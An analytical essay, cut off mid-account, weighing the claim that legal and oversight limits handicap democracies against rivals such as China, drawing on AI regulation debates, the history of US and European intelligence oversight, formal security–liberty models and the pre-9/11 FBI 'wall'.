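# Do legal and oversight constraints handicap democracies in technology competition?

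## The claim, and the intelligence rules that can test it

Democracies limit what their companies and government agencies may do with technology, and they have courts, auditors, regulators and parliamentary committees enforce the limits. Opponents of particular limits have long argued that these are a handicap, because a rival state without them will move faster. They have made this argument about antitrust law, privacy law and controls on wiretapping, and in recent years most often about artificial intelligence, with China as the rival. The dispute over wiretapping has left a long record. From the 1970s on, the US Congress, and later European parliaments and courts, put intelligence services under judges and inspectors while those services were working against the Soviet Union, other hostile states and terrorist groups.

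### Who makes the claim

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US vice president JD Vance told leaders, "Excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry," as Dmitracova reported in *Excessive regulation could ‘kill’ AI industry, JD Vance tells government leaders*. The quotation does not mention a rival, but in November 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (Axios, 2025) reports that Huang complained that rules under consideration in US states could amount to "50 new regulations", and that Beijing was subsidising energy for companies that ran Chinese chips. The subsidies are unrelated to American law, so even by Huang's account regulation explains only part of the danger. Huang soon softened his forecast and said China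 was "nanoseconds behind America", as Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) recall in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*.

A month later President Trump made the claim federal policy. In an executive order that the Federal Register (2025) printed on 16 December, he wrote that to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to list the "onerous" ones. Trump's stated reason was that fifty different state regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, but the order doesn't estimate how much harder.

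Trump returned to the theme in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump answered that the United States was ahead and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but warned against losing America's edge over China. Neither man rejects every rule, but they dispute how much regulation the United States can adopt without losing its lead.

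Few versions of the claim come with numbers. One exception is Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from the end of 2024, which puts the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act at about €400,000 per company and cites a projected 20% fall in European AI investment over five years. But those figures compare Europe with the United States, while the commentary's conclusion concerns the United States and China. Using them to support that conclusion requires assuming that Chinese developers carry no comparable burden, and the commentary offers no evidence for this.

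Besides the China argument, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) lists opponents' arguments that Congress is too slow to regulate a fast-moving technology and that fears of catastrophe are overblown. Either could be right even if the claim about rivals is wrong.

The claim is older than the current models, and companies have often used it against rules that threatened them in particular. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, traced its use in an essay from around 2023. In 2018 a press photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". A year later Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook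 published a paper on the national security dangers of antitrust bills. Former defence and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to. The companies' self-interest doesn't make the claim false, but the Chinese government later tightened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, which weakens Sandberg's contrast.

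By 2026 the companies no longer agreed. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei on the need to slow down. The following month, Parrack (2026) argued against the claim in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, concluding that pacing "looks affordable for the US". Pacing means deliberately running frontier research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack reasons that the American advantage lies much more in computing power, roughly nine times China's, than in a research lead of a few months. One leading US laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those numbers, an American laboratory could slow down considerably and still keep level. The estimate is rough, since nobody knows well how much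 research speeds up when more machines work on it in parallel, and Parrack assumes that pacing is wise on safety grounds. Still, a deliberate slowdown is a much heavier restriction than the reporting duties and paperwork that most objections concern.

### Four links

The claim is in fact a chain, and it needs four things to be true together. Take "constraint" to mean a legal rule or oversight procedure that limits what an agency or company may do, or makes it justify what it does. Then:

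1. The constraint costs effort.
2. The effort would otherwise have produced something useful.
3. The rival bears no equal burden.
4. The difference changes who leads.

A rule's compliance cost is the staff, money and time that go into meeting it. This is the easiest cost to measure, because lawyers and hours can be counted, and many arguments are based on it alone. A rule's operational cost is the useful work lost because of it, such as a threat that analysts missed or a product that shipped late. Operational cost can't be inferred from compliance cost, because an hour of form-filling may displace either valuable work or waste, and the benefits of some required work outweigh the effort. Parrack points out that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and that a steadier pace might have avoided some of this. Operational cost can also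 exceed anything the text of the rule demands when staff over-comply, holding back from lawful action because they misunderstand the rule or fear punishment.

Even a real operational burden hurts a country's competitive position only to the extent that its rival avoids a similar one. The competitive penalty is the difference between the two burdens.

Suppose an American law requires a company to assign thirty engineers to document and screen its chatbot's training data, when they would otherwise have improved the product. The company loses useful work, but its competitor in Hangzhou also has a law to obey. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama explain that in practice developers must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data. If that also takes thirty engineers,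 the American company is at no disadvantage. If it takes twenty, the disadvantage is the work of ten engineers, and counting all thirty would overstate it threefold.

The example is invented, but the Chinese rules are real, and they are growing. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI, according to Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*. However, the Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in China and exempt internal research, so they may have little effect on a laboratory training a model for its own use or for the army. Written rules also do not guarantee enforcement, as the AI Now Institute cautions in its own account of Chinese privacy law. Still, the example shows that the rival's burden needs to be measured, not assumed to be zero because the rival is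 an autocracy.

A rule that slows American developers may even slow China. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) summarises an argument that Chinese progress depends closely on the pace of American progress. The argument has some merit if Chinese developers learn by imitating American models.

The last link depends on how large the delay is compared with America's lead. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that overregulation could lose America a lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). Let *L* be the lead in months, *d* the delay that a rule causes American developers, and *r* any delay to Chinese developers over the same period, from their own rules or from having less to imitate. The new lead is *L* − *d* + *r*, so China moves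 ahead only if *d* − *r* is greater than *L*. On Sacks's lower figure, a testing requirement that delays American developers by two months and has no Chinese counterpart shrinks the lead from six months to four.

That sum understates the effect of regulation if the delay recurs. If each new generation of models were delayed by the same two months, and testing one did not overlap with training the next, the Americans would be behind by the fourth generation. Huang's worry about fifty regulations is similar, since each may be tolerable even if the total is not. So the test has to be applied to all the rules together as well as to each one. A smaller lead may also matter before it disappears, for instance because it leaves less time to fix a dangerous model.

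Another objection is that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because better AI builds better AI. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, making this argument. This claim raises the stakes of losing the lead, but it is much weaker evidence that a modest rule would lose it. If a country's rate of progress depends only on how far it has already come, a two-month pause shortens its lead by two months, however fast progress becomes. Each month of lead does matter more as progress speeds up.

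### Why intelligence services are a useful test

Nobody can yet test the whole chain for AI, because most of the rules are new and the race is unfinished. For intelligence services, the rules are up to half a century old. Their work is urgent, so a delay of days can matter and someone will usually complain about it. They also face real adversaries, and the third link comes nearest to holding by itself here, because the KGB, the Soviet security service, did not seek an independent judge's approval before tapping a telephone. If oversight handicaps democracies anywhere, the effect should be visible in intelligence work. The rules also became tighter or looser on known dates, so researchers can compare the periods before and after each change. Auditors and inspectors with access to classified files have examined the results, which rarely happens inside a private company.

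Unlike companies, state agencies have no customers to lose, and investors don't move abroad because a warrant took a week. Much of the record is also secret, and the agencies control a good part of what outsiders see.

The rules take two basic forms, prior approval and after-the-fact review. Under prior approval, an agency must get permission before it acts, for example from a court or a supervisor. This adds delay and paperwork to every request, including sound ones. A low refusal rate is weak evidence of how strict the approver is, because officials tend not to submit requests they expect to fail. Under after-the-fact review, the agency acts first, and auditors, inspectors, courts or parliament examine the action later. This avoids delay at the start, but the agency must keep records and spend time answering questions, and its officials may become timid. Reviewers also find abuses only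 after they have happened. Requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an AI model would be prior approval, while requiring them to report accidents supports after-the-fact review.

Most surveillance laws mix the two, and their emergency clauses turn one into the other. Under the American law on national security wiretaps, the attorney general may approve an urgent tap first and apply to the court afterwards. The 1978 statute allowed 24 hours to apply, and since 2008 the limit has been seven days. Anyone who blames such a law for a missed threat therefore has to explain why the emergency route would not have worked.

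### The American rules

Before the 1970s, presidents and attorneys general approved national security wiretaps on their own authority, and Congress asked few questions. In January 1975, after press reports of domestic spying by the CIA, the Senate set up a special committee under Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee published its main findings in 1976. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters in the United States between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies. The FBI had run a covert programme to disrupt civil rights and antiwar groups, and had mailed Martin Luther King an anonymous package that he took as an invitation to suicide. The committee blamed no single party or president, since the abuses had gone on for decades under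 presidents of both parties.

Congress responded by creating a court and permanent intelligence committees, the Senate's in 1976 and the House's in 1977. A 1980 law required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed". The committees mostly review activities after the fact, although they also control budgets and hear of some covert operations in advance.

Since the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government has needed a judge's approval before wiretapping someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. It must show a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA Court), probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, whereas an ordinary criminal warrant requires probable cause of a crime. The court sits mostly in secret and as a rule hears only the government's side. The government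 must also follow "minimisation" procedures, which restrict what it may keep and share about Americans. FISA did not cover most of what the NSA did abroad, where the agency kept listening to foreigners without a judge's approval, so the heaviest American constraint never applied to the larger part of the contest with the Soviet Union.

As passed in 1978, FISA required officials to certify that foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of a wiretap. In October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, the Patriot Act required only that it be "a significant purpose", which made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to work together. President Bush went further and secretly let the NSA intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court order. When the New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, officials defended it by arguing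 that FISA was too slow, which is the handicap claim applied to intelligence.

Congress settled the matter in 2008 by adding Section 702 to FISA. It let the government collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants, and compel American companies such as email providers to help. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certified the kinds of intelligence they sought. The FISA Court reviewed these certifications and the rules for choosing targets and handling the results, but analysts picked the individual targets. This was much looser than the 1978 procedure, but it restored court review, which the secret programme had lacked.

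The collection also swept in Americans' messages, because foreigners write to Americans. An FBI agent could then search the stored data for an American's name or email address without a warrant, a search known as a US person query. Critics saw this as the law's central fault. *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that campaigns for civil liberties, describes the law as letting the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. Meanwhile, outside review had grown. Congress had made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes, an independent agency. In 2015, two years after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of domestic telephone records and provided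 for outside lawyers to argue before the FISA Court.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of April 2024 tightened the rules on these queries after official findings of improper searches by the FBI. Agents now had to record the reason for a US person query and, except in an emergency, get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before running it. A search involving a politician or a journalist needed higher-level clearance. RISAA barred most searches meant only to find evidence of an ordinary crime, and it ordered the Justice Department to audit every US person query the FBI made. An amendment to require a judge's warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. Most of the prior approval that RISAA added therefore came from within the FBI, which was quicker than going to a court but less independent. RISAA also renewed Section 702 for only two years, and the authority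 expired on 12 June 2026.

### The European rules

European governments adopted prior approval later, and several extended it to surveillance of foreigners abroad. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 introduced what officials call the double lock. A minister signs the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases the minister's signature is enough at first, and the commissioner decides within three working days. The commissioner's office also inspects the agencies afterwards, and a separate tribunal hears complaints. Along with the extra approval step, the Act gave the agencies explicit legal authority for bulk interception, the collection of communications in large quantities for later searching.

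The Dutch intelligence act of 2017 separates the two kinds of control more sharply. After a minister authorises a hacking operation, a wiretap or bulk interception, a small independent board rules on whether the permission is lawful, and a negative ruling blocks the operation. Most of the board's members have served as judges. A different committee reviews what the services did. The services complained about the burden, which the national Court of Audit later examined.

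In Germany the pressure came from judges. The foreign intelligence service, the BND, had treated foreigners abroad as outside the protection of the constitution. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the secrecy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press bind German authorities wherever they act, whatever the nationality of the people affected. The court allowed bulk interception of foreign traffic but gave the legislature until the end of 2021 to define its permitted purposes, protect the confidential contacts of journalists and lawyers, and create independent oversight with powers like those of a court. Parliament then passed a law that set up an Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022.

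In May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights set a general standard for bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about the British system that the 2016 Act had replaced. The court held that a state may intercept communications in bulk if it provides "end-to-end safeguards": approval at the outset by a body independent of the executive, an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage, and supervision with independent review afterwards. The old British system failed because ministers alone approved the warrants, applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and terms tied to a particular person did not need prior authorisation.

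Russia was bound by the same human rights convention until 2022, and Russian law also required a court's permission for a wiretap. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that the security services had direct technical access to the telephone networks and could listen to calls without showing anyone a court's permission.

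## What formal models and legal theory predict

The second of the four links seems the safest for intelligence work, but in mathematical models it depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. A wiretap that waits a week for a judge's signature collects nothing that week, so requiring approval seems bound to reduce security. Legal scholars debated that inference after the 11 September attacks, and political scientists later built it into such models.

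### The trade-off thesis

In *Terror in the Balance*, the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue that the government should have wide latitude to adjust liberties in an emergency, and that judges should not second-guess its security policy or interfere on constitutional grounds. They adapt a diagram from economics, plotting every possible policy by how much security and how much liberty it yields. The outer edge of the plot is the security–liberty frontier. Vermeule (2014) restates the idea in *Security and Liberty*, explaining that a government below the frontier can improve both at once, while a government on it can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other.

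Deference to the government doesn't follow from the frontier alone, since a government might sit below it or choose the wrong point on it. Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), which introduced Posner and Vermeule's *Terror in the Balance*, supplies the missing premises that the government makes no systematic cognitive errors, aims at the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as to curtail it when one begins. If so, officials have already found the best point, and judicial review "cannot improve matters". These premises are strong, but Posner and Vermeule could rely on a weaker one, that judges would make more mistakes than officials do. A reviewer of the book accepts that officials mean as well here as in any other field but still wants judges to check that each action is reasonable, as they do with other agencies.

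If the thesis is right, the handicap claim follows almost directly for intelligence. Every rule that protects liberty makes an agency on the liberty-security frontier less effective, while a rival that places no value on liberty can choose the point with the most security. The handicap is the difference in security between the two points.

### Rules under pressure

*In Case of Emergency* (Holmes 2009) disputes the premise about errors. Holmes, a law professor at New York University, describes two nurses who came to give Holmes's daughter a blood transfusion while she was in a coma. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from the chart, then they swapped and read again. They knew that delay was dangerous, but they followed this script because people in a hurry make fatal mistakes. Holmes concludes that urgency is a reason for rules, because people under stress freeze, or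 fixate on one danger and miss another. Holmes adds that rules help because a team can rehearse them in advance, which it can't do with discretion.

One objection is that hospitals see the same emergencies repeatedly, while a terrorist with a nuclear weapon would be new. Holmes replies that a new threat need not be urgent. Firefighters need fixed commands because a burning house leaves no time for debate. The danger of nuclear terrorism will last for decades, which leaves time to consult, so Holmes recommends rules about how to decide, such as requiring a second opinion before major surgery. A FISA application resembles that second opinion.

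The analogy is limited because the two sets of rules had different purposes. The hospital adopted its blood-type script to save the patient, and would presumably drop it if it failed. Congress passed FISA to protect people from the agencies, and did not choose its rules for their usefulness in catching spies. One of Holmes's own footnotes describes a legal protection that blocked a rule that improved performance. A five-step checklist cut bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units by two thirds within three months, and then a federal office forbade it for violating the right of patients and staff to informed consent.

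Goldsmith (2012), who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President Bush, argues in *Power and Constraint* that the many small constraints committees, government lawyers, courts and the press placed on the presidency after 2001 strengthened it. On this account, Congress and the public accept a power more readily once outsiders have reviewed it, and an official who acts with a court's approval has less to fear from a later investigation. Goldsmith's main example is military detention. Between 2009 and 2011 the number of people the United States was detaining in Afghanistan more than tripled, yet the Afghan government and allied governments complained much less. The political scientist Michael Colaresi has used cross-country data to test a related theory, that oversight wins public consent for secret work.

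On this view, avoiding review also has disadvantages. The New Republic's *Counsel, Legal and Illegal* quotes Goldsmith's judgement that Bush would probably have escaped heavier judicial requirements by holding the informal tribunals that the Geneva Conventions call for, or by asking Congress in 2004 to support the detention programme. The secret wiretapping programme fits this account less well. After the press exposed it, Congress restored the FISA Court's role but gave the agencies a looser law than the one they had evaded.

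*Power and Constraint* also has critics who doubt how much the constraints it describes limit the president. *An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, an essay on the book, calls its theory of accountability thin because senior officials went unpunished for torture and extraordinary rendition, the secret transfer of prisoners to other countries. If reviewers approve nearly everything, review will hardly hinder the president, but then the example is poor evidence about rules that do restrict what a government can do.

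The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected in 2003 to the image of balancing liberty against security. People who use it rarely say whose liberty and whose security they mean, although a minority may lose liberty while everyone else gains security. He also argued that taking away a liberty does not guarantee any gain in security. His later chapter *Safety and Security* examines what the word "security" covers. Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, distinguishes the claim that liberty and security trade off from the image of a pair of scales, two ideas that people often conflate, and finds both flawed.

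Vermeule answers that none of the critiques undermines the thesis, and that some only redefine liberty as a part of security, or security as a part of liberty. His answer has some force against Holmes, because the thesis allows for a hospital to move towards the frontier when its staff start washing their hands. But it also means that the thesis can't show that any particular rule reduces security without evidence that the agency was on the frontier to begin with.

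### An agency with its own interests

Dragu (2011), in *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?*, replaces the well-meaning government with an antiterrorist agency that finds its work a burden. The agency chooses its level of effort, *x*, at the same time as a terrorist organisation chooses its level of activity, *y*, so neither sees the other's choice. The chance of a successful attack rises with *y* and falls with *x*. An attack harms the agency and benefits the organisation, and each side finds its own actions a burden. Neither sets the level of privacy protection, but stronger protection makes plotting easier for the organisation and detection harder for the agency.

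Suppose that lawmakers weaken the protection. Plotting becomes harder, so the terrorists do less of it at any given level of agency effort. With less plotting to detect, an additional hour of the agency's work prevents less, which leads the agency to reduce its effort. But detection also becomes easier, which leads the agency to increase its effort. Attacks become more common if the reduction in effort caused by less plotting outweighs all the other effects.

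*The Moral Hazard of Terrorism Prevention* (Dragu 2017), a paper on free speech, uses a closely related game. If the agency chooses effort *x* and the terrorists choose activity *y*, the chance of a successful attack is *y*(1 − *x*). The agency's payoff falls by *x*²/2 for its effort and by 1 if an attack succeeds. The terrorists' payoff falls by *ky*²/2 for their activity, where *k* rises as legal protections weaken, and rises by 1 if an attack succeeds. The agency does best with *x* = *y* and the terrorists with *y* = (1 − *x*)/*k*, so both choose 1/(1 + *k*). Dragu uses the two lower rows of this table, and the top row comes from the same equations.

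| Legal protections | *k* | Effort and activity | Chance of attack | Agency's loss from attacks and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1/3 | 0.75 | 18.75% | 0.47 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.38 |
| Weak | 3 | 0.25 | 18.75% | 0.22 |

Weakening privacy protection from strong to medium makes an attack more likely, but the agency still prefers medium protection because the effort it saves matters more to it than the added risk. Weakening protection from medium to weak makes an attack less likely again, so in this model stronger privacy protection can either help or harm security.

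The perverse case depends on the assumption that the agency reduces its effort when the threat shrinks. If it had to keep its effort at 0.75, the move from strong to medium protection would cut the terrorists' activity to 0.25 and the chance of an attack to about 6%. Cheaper detection, which the table leaves out, would also make the perverse case rarer. And a real agency with a fixed budget might move staff from terrorism to another target, such as a foreign spy service, instead of doing less, so the effort saved would still be useful.

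The prediction that the agency will want weaker privacy protection is more robust. Weaker protection always leaves the agency with fewer plots to pursue, and in the 2011 model it also makes the agency's tools easier to use, while other people lose the privacy. An agency in Dragu's model would therefore object to a privacy rule whether or not the rule harmed security, so its objection is not evidence for or against harm.

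Dragu's 2017 paper also considers the effect of expected changes in the law. If everyone expects lawmakers to respond to an attack by moving from medium to weak protection, an attack would later benefit the agency, so preventing one matters slightly less to it. In Dragu's example, the agency's effort falls from 0.50 to about 0.45, the terrorists' activity rises to about 0.53, and the chance of an attack rises from 25% to 29%.

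A government may even gain from a limit on its own power. *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (Dragu and Polborn, 2014) models an elected executive that chooses how repressive its counterterrorism will be, and communities where terrorists might hide that choose how much to help, for example by passing on suspicions. Repression makes these communities care less about helping. Because the measures are secret, people respond to the repression they expect, so the executive would get no credit for quietly holding back. Since votes depend on whether an attack happens, it uses more repression than is in its own interest. A publicly known legal limit just below that level solves the problem, because the executive loses almost nothing by giving up the last bit of repression and gains cooperation it could not otherwise have had.

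This works for limits within some range below the executive's own choice, and a much stricter limit could do more harm than good. *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (2015), Dragu and Polborn's summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*, goes further than their article by claiming that security "always increases" under explicit limits. The article proves that the benefits of prevention minus its costs increase, and that public pressure for more security does not make attacks more likely if lawmakers adjust the limit optimally. The summary's case for putting the burden of proof on officials who ask for discretion is better supported. The benefit of a limit also requires people to know about it and believe in it, which is harder when a court sits mostly in secret.

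### Which searches a rule removes

These models treat an agency's work as a single quantity, but rules remove particular pieces of work, and some are worth far more than others. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 database searches a year. A hundred follow strong leads, and each has a 30% chance of a useful find. Four hundred have a 4% chance each, and 500, which staff run mostly out of routine, have a 0.8% chance each. The agency can expect 30 + 16 + 4 = 50 useful finds a year. Now suppose a new rule removes half of the searches.

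Suppose staff run 1,000 searches that produce 50 finds, then have to cut the searches by half. If they drop the 500 least promising, they lose 4 finds. If they drop 500 at random, they lose 25. If they can recognise only 250 of the weak searches and choose the other 250 at random from the rest, they lose 18. The steep drop in FBI searches after the rules tightened therefore can't by itself show how much intelligence the bureau lost.

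Which of these happens depends a good deal on the form of the rule. If every request requires the same half hour of paperwork, analysts will mostly skip the searches they think aren't worth half an hour. A ban on a category, such as searches for Americans' names, applies however promising the search is. If the banned category happened to contain the 500 best searches, the agency would lose 46 of its 50 finds. Over-compliance is probably closer to the random case, or worse, because staff who fear punishment avoid whatever looks legally risky, and some risky searches, such as one on an American in contact with a terrorist group, are also promising.

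Dropping weak searches also frees time. If the agency spends that time on its hundred strong leads and raises their success rate from 30% to 34%, it makes up for the four lost finds, though paperwork on the remaining searches will take some of that time. The best counterargument is that some finds matter more than others. Four lost finds a year are a small share, but one of them might have been a bomb plot, and nobody can rank searches well by their chance of finding something so rare.

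### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

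When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one wins. If its lead over the second team is Δ and the enmity between teams is *e*, its safety level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1. For example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 give a safety level of 0.5. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would give it a payoff below 0.2. Losing gives it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety enough to win.

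Armstrong and colleagues include no regulator in their model, but the same reasoning shows the effect of regulation, such as a law requiring a safety level of at least 0.6.

| Who must obey | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Leader only | Runner-up | just under 0.3 | just over 70% |
| Runner-up only | Leader | 0.9 | 10% |
| Both | Leader | 0.9 | 10% |

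When the law binds only the leader, the handicap claim is correct. The runner-up does better by winning with a safety level just under 0.3 than by losing, which would give it 0.24, so the leader loses the race and a disaster becomes more likely. When the law binds only the runner-up, the leader can raise its safety to 0.9 without being overtaken. Extending the law to the leader changes nothing, because the leader already does more than the law requires. The benefit of a shared rule therefore comes from the runner-up's compliance.

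In this example, a rule that binds only the leader does no harm if it requires a safety level of 0.5 or less, because the leader would choose 0.5 anyway. A longer lead or less enmity raises that threshold, and at full enmity the threshold equals the lead. If the law requires the leader alone to be perfectly safe, the runner-up wins with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster is about 30%, lower than with no law. Someone who cares about disaster might accept that law, but someone who cares only about national advantage would not.

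Disclosure can raise the risk of disaster in this model as well. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows either capability, including its own, and two thirds if both teams know both. A reporting duty that shows rivals how close they are could therefore make both more reckless.

The model assumes that safety only slows development and that capabilities are fixed, and analyses from 2026 give reasons to relax both assumptions. Parrack's point about OpenAI's failed training runs suggests that some caution saves as much time as it takes. Parrack also makes the pace of research depend on computing power, so a leader with more machines can take more precautions without losing its lead, much as if Δ were larger.

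Imitation, the mechanism behind the argument that regulating American AI could slow China, changes the result more. Suppose that the runner-up's score falls by a fraction *i* of whatever the leader spends on safety, because there is less to copy. The leader can then hold a safety level of Δ/(*e* − *i*) before undercutting becomes worthwhile, as long as *i* is smaller than *e*. With *i* = 0.2 in the example, this limit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the law that sets safety at 0.6 no longer makes the leader lose the race. However, nobody has measured *i* or established how many months a lead of 0.3 in the model represents.

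## Official inquiries into failures blamed on legal limits

Formal models can show how a rule might deprive an agency of something valuable, but not whether any rule has done so. After a disaster, official investigators look for evidence of such a loss in emails, case files and interviews. The strongest American case from these inquiries concerns "the wall", which separated FBI agents who gathered intelligence from the agents and prosecutors who built criminal cases. Many officials came to believe that the wall had helped the hijackers of 11 September 2001.

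### How the wall went up

Because a FISA order requires no evidence of a crime, a prosecutor who could not get a criminal warrant might try to use an intelligence wiretap instead. Courts developed the "primary purpose" test to prevent this, drawing on *United States v. Truong Dinh Hung*, a 1980 appeal about surveillance that predated FISA. The appeals court held that the government needed no criminal warrant while it was listening "primarily" for foreign intelligence, but that this purpose became doubtful once prosecutors took a central role. According to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, failing the test could lead a trial judge to throw out the evidence or the FISA Court to refuse the wiretap.

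Through the 1980s, FBI agents still briefed lawyers in the Justice Department's Criminal Division, who could advise them on how to keep a prosecution possible but could not run the investigation. In February 1994, the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. Richard Scruggs had just taken over the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review (the review office), which presented FISA applications to the court. Scruggs feared that agents and prosecutors had worked together so closely on the Ames case that the government's sworn statements of purpose could be challenged. He proposed requiring agents to get the review office's permission before talking to any prosecutor, and setting up a "Chinese wall" to divide both the lawyers and the investigators.

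The Criminal Division and the FBI objected, and Attorney General Janet Reno rejected the idea in the procedures she issued in July 1995. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe 2004), a staff monograph for the 9/11 Commission, shows that these procedures were modest. They required the FBI to tell the Criminal Division when an intelligence case turned up signs of a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could give advice to preserve a possible prosecution but could not direct the investigation. The procedures covered only information the FBI collected in its own intelligence cases, not CIA or NSA reports, and did not limit sharing between FBI agents.

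Agents still went to the review office for permission to contact prosecutors, and more often than not it advised them to stay away. The FBI's deputy director, Robert Bryant, warned that breaking this supposed rule was a "career stopper". Three official reports between 1999 and 2001 described the result. According to one, the FBI and the review office treated the Criminal Division as "radioactive" in any case where they even hoped for a FISA order. In 1997 a working group considered having Reno reaffirm the procedures, but saw little point in a memorandum that only repeated them.

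The FISA Court then made the wall stricter. In December 1999 the government feared attacks timed for the millennium and wanted many new wiretaps on people linked to Osama bin Laden, whom prosecutors had already indicted. To keep the intelligence and criminal investigations apart, the court barred sharing anything from these wiretaps with prosecutors, or with FBI agents on the bin Laden criminal cases, without its permission. It lifted this restriction in March 2000, when the wiretaps had ended, but restored it after the review office admitted to errors in about 100 applications. Many of these applications described the intelligence and criminal teams as separate when the same agents had worked on both. From October 2000 everyone who read the material had to acknowledge the restriction by signing a form that agents called "a contempt letter". In March 2001 the court stopped accepting affidavits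 from one FBI supervisor whose statements had again proved untrue.

### On the analyst's desk

In 2001, FBI analysts mostly encountered these rules as a warning printed on NSA reports. Unless a report showed a direct threat to life, nobody could pass it to criminal investigators or prosecutors without the NSA's approval. Most NSA reports did not draw on FISA wiretaps, but the agency put the warning on all its counterterrorism reports. It told the Justice Department that checking each one first would have slowed them all down. As a result, analysts could not tell from a report whether the restriction was legally necessary. After al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS Cole in October 2000, the FBI had several analysts on that investigation just to track the signed forms needed for compliance.

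An agent in a field office had to choose between opening an intelligence case and a criminal one, and the choice was hard to reverse. Once an intelligence case was open, the agent had to go through headquarters to get the Criminal Division's permission to approach the local federal prosecutor. But if the agent sought a criminal warrant first and failed, the FISA Court might suspect that a later application was a way to get around the criminal rules. FBI staff called this the "smell test".

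### Moussaoui's laptop

On 15 August 2001 a flight school near Minneapolis told the FBI about a student, Zacarias Moussaoui. He had no pilot's licence, had paid more than $8,000 in cash and said he only wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him the next day for overstaying his permitted visit, and he refused to let anyone search his laptop and papers. The Minneapolis agents thought he might be planning a hijacking.

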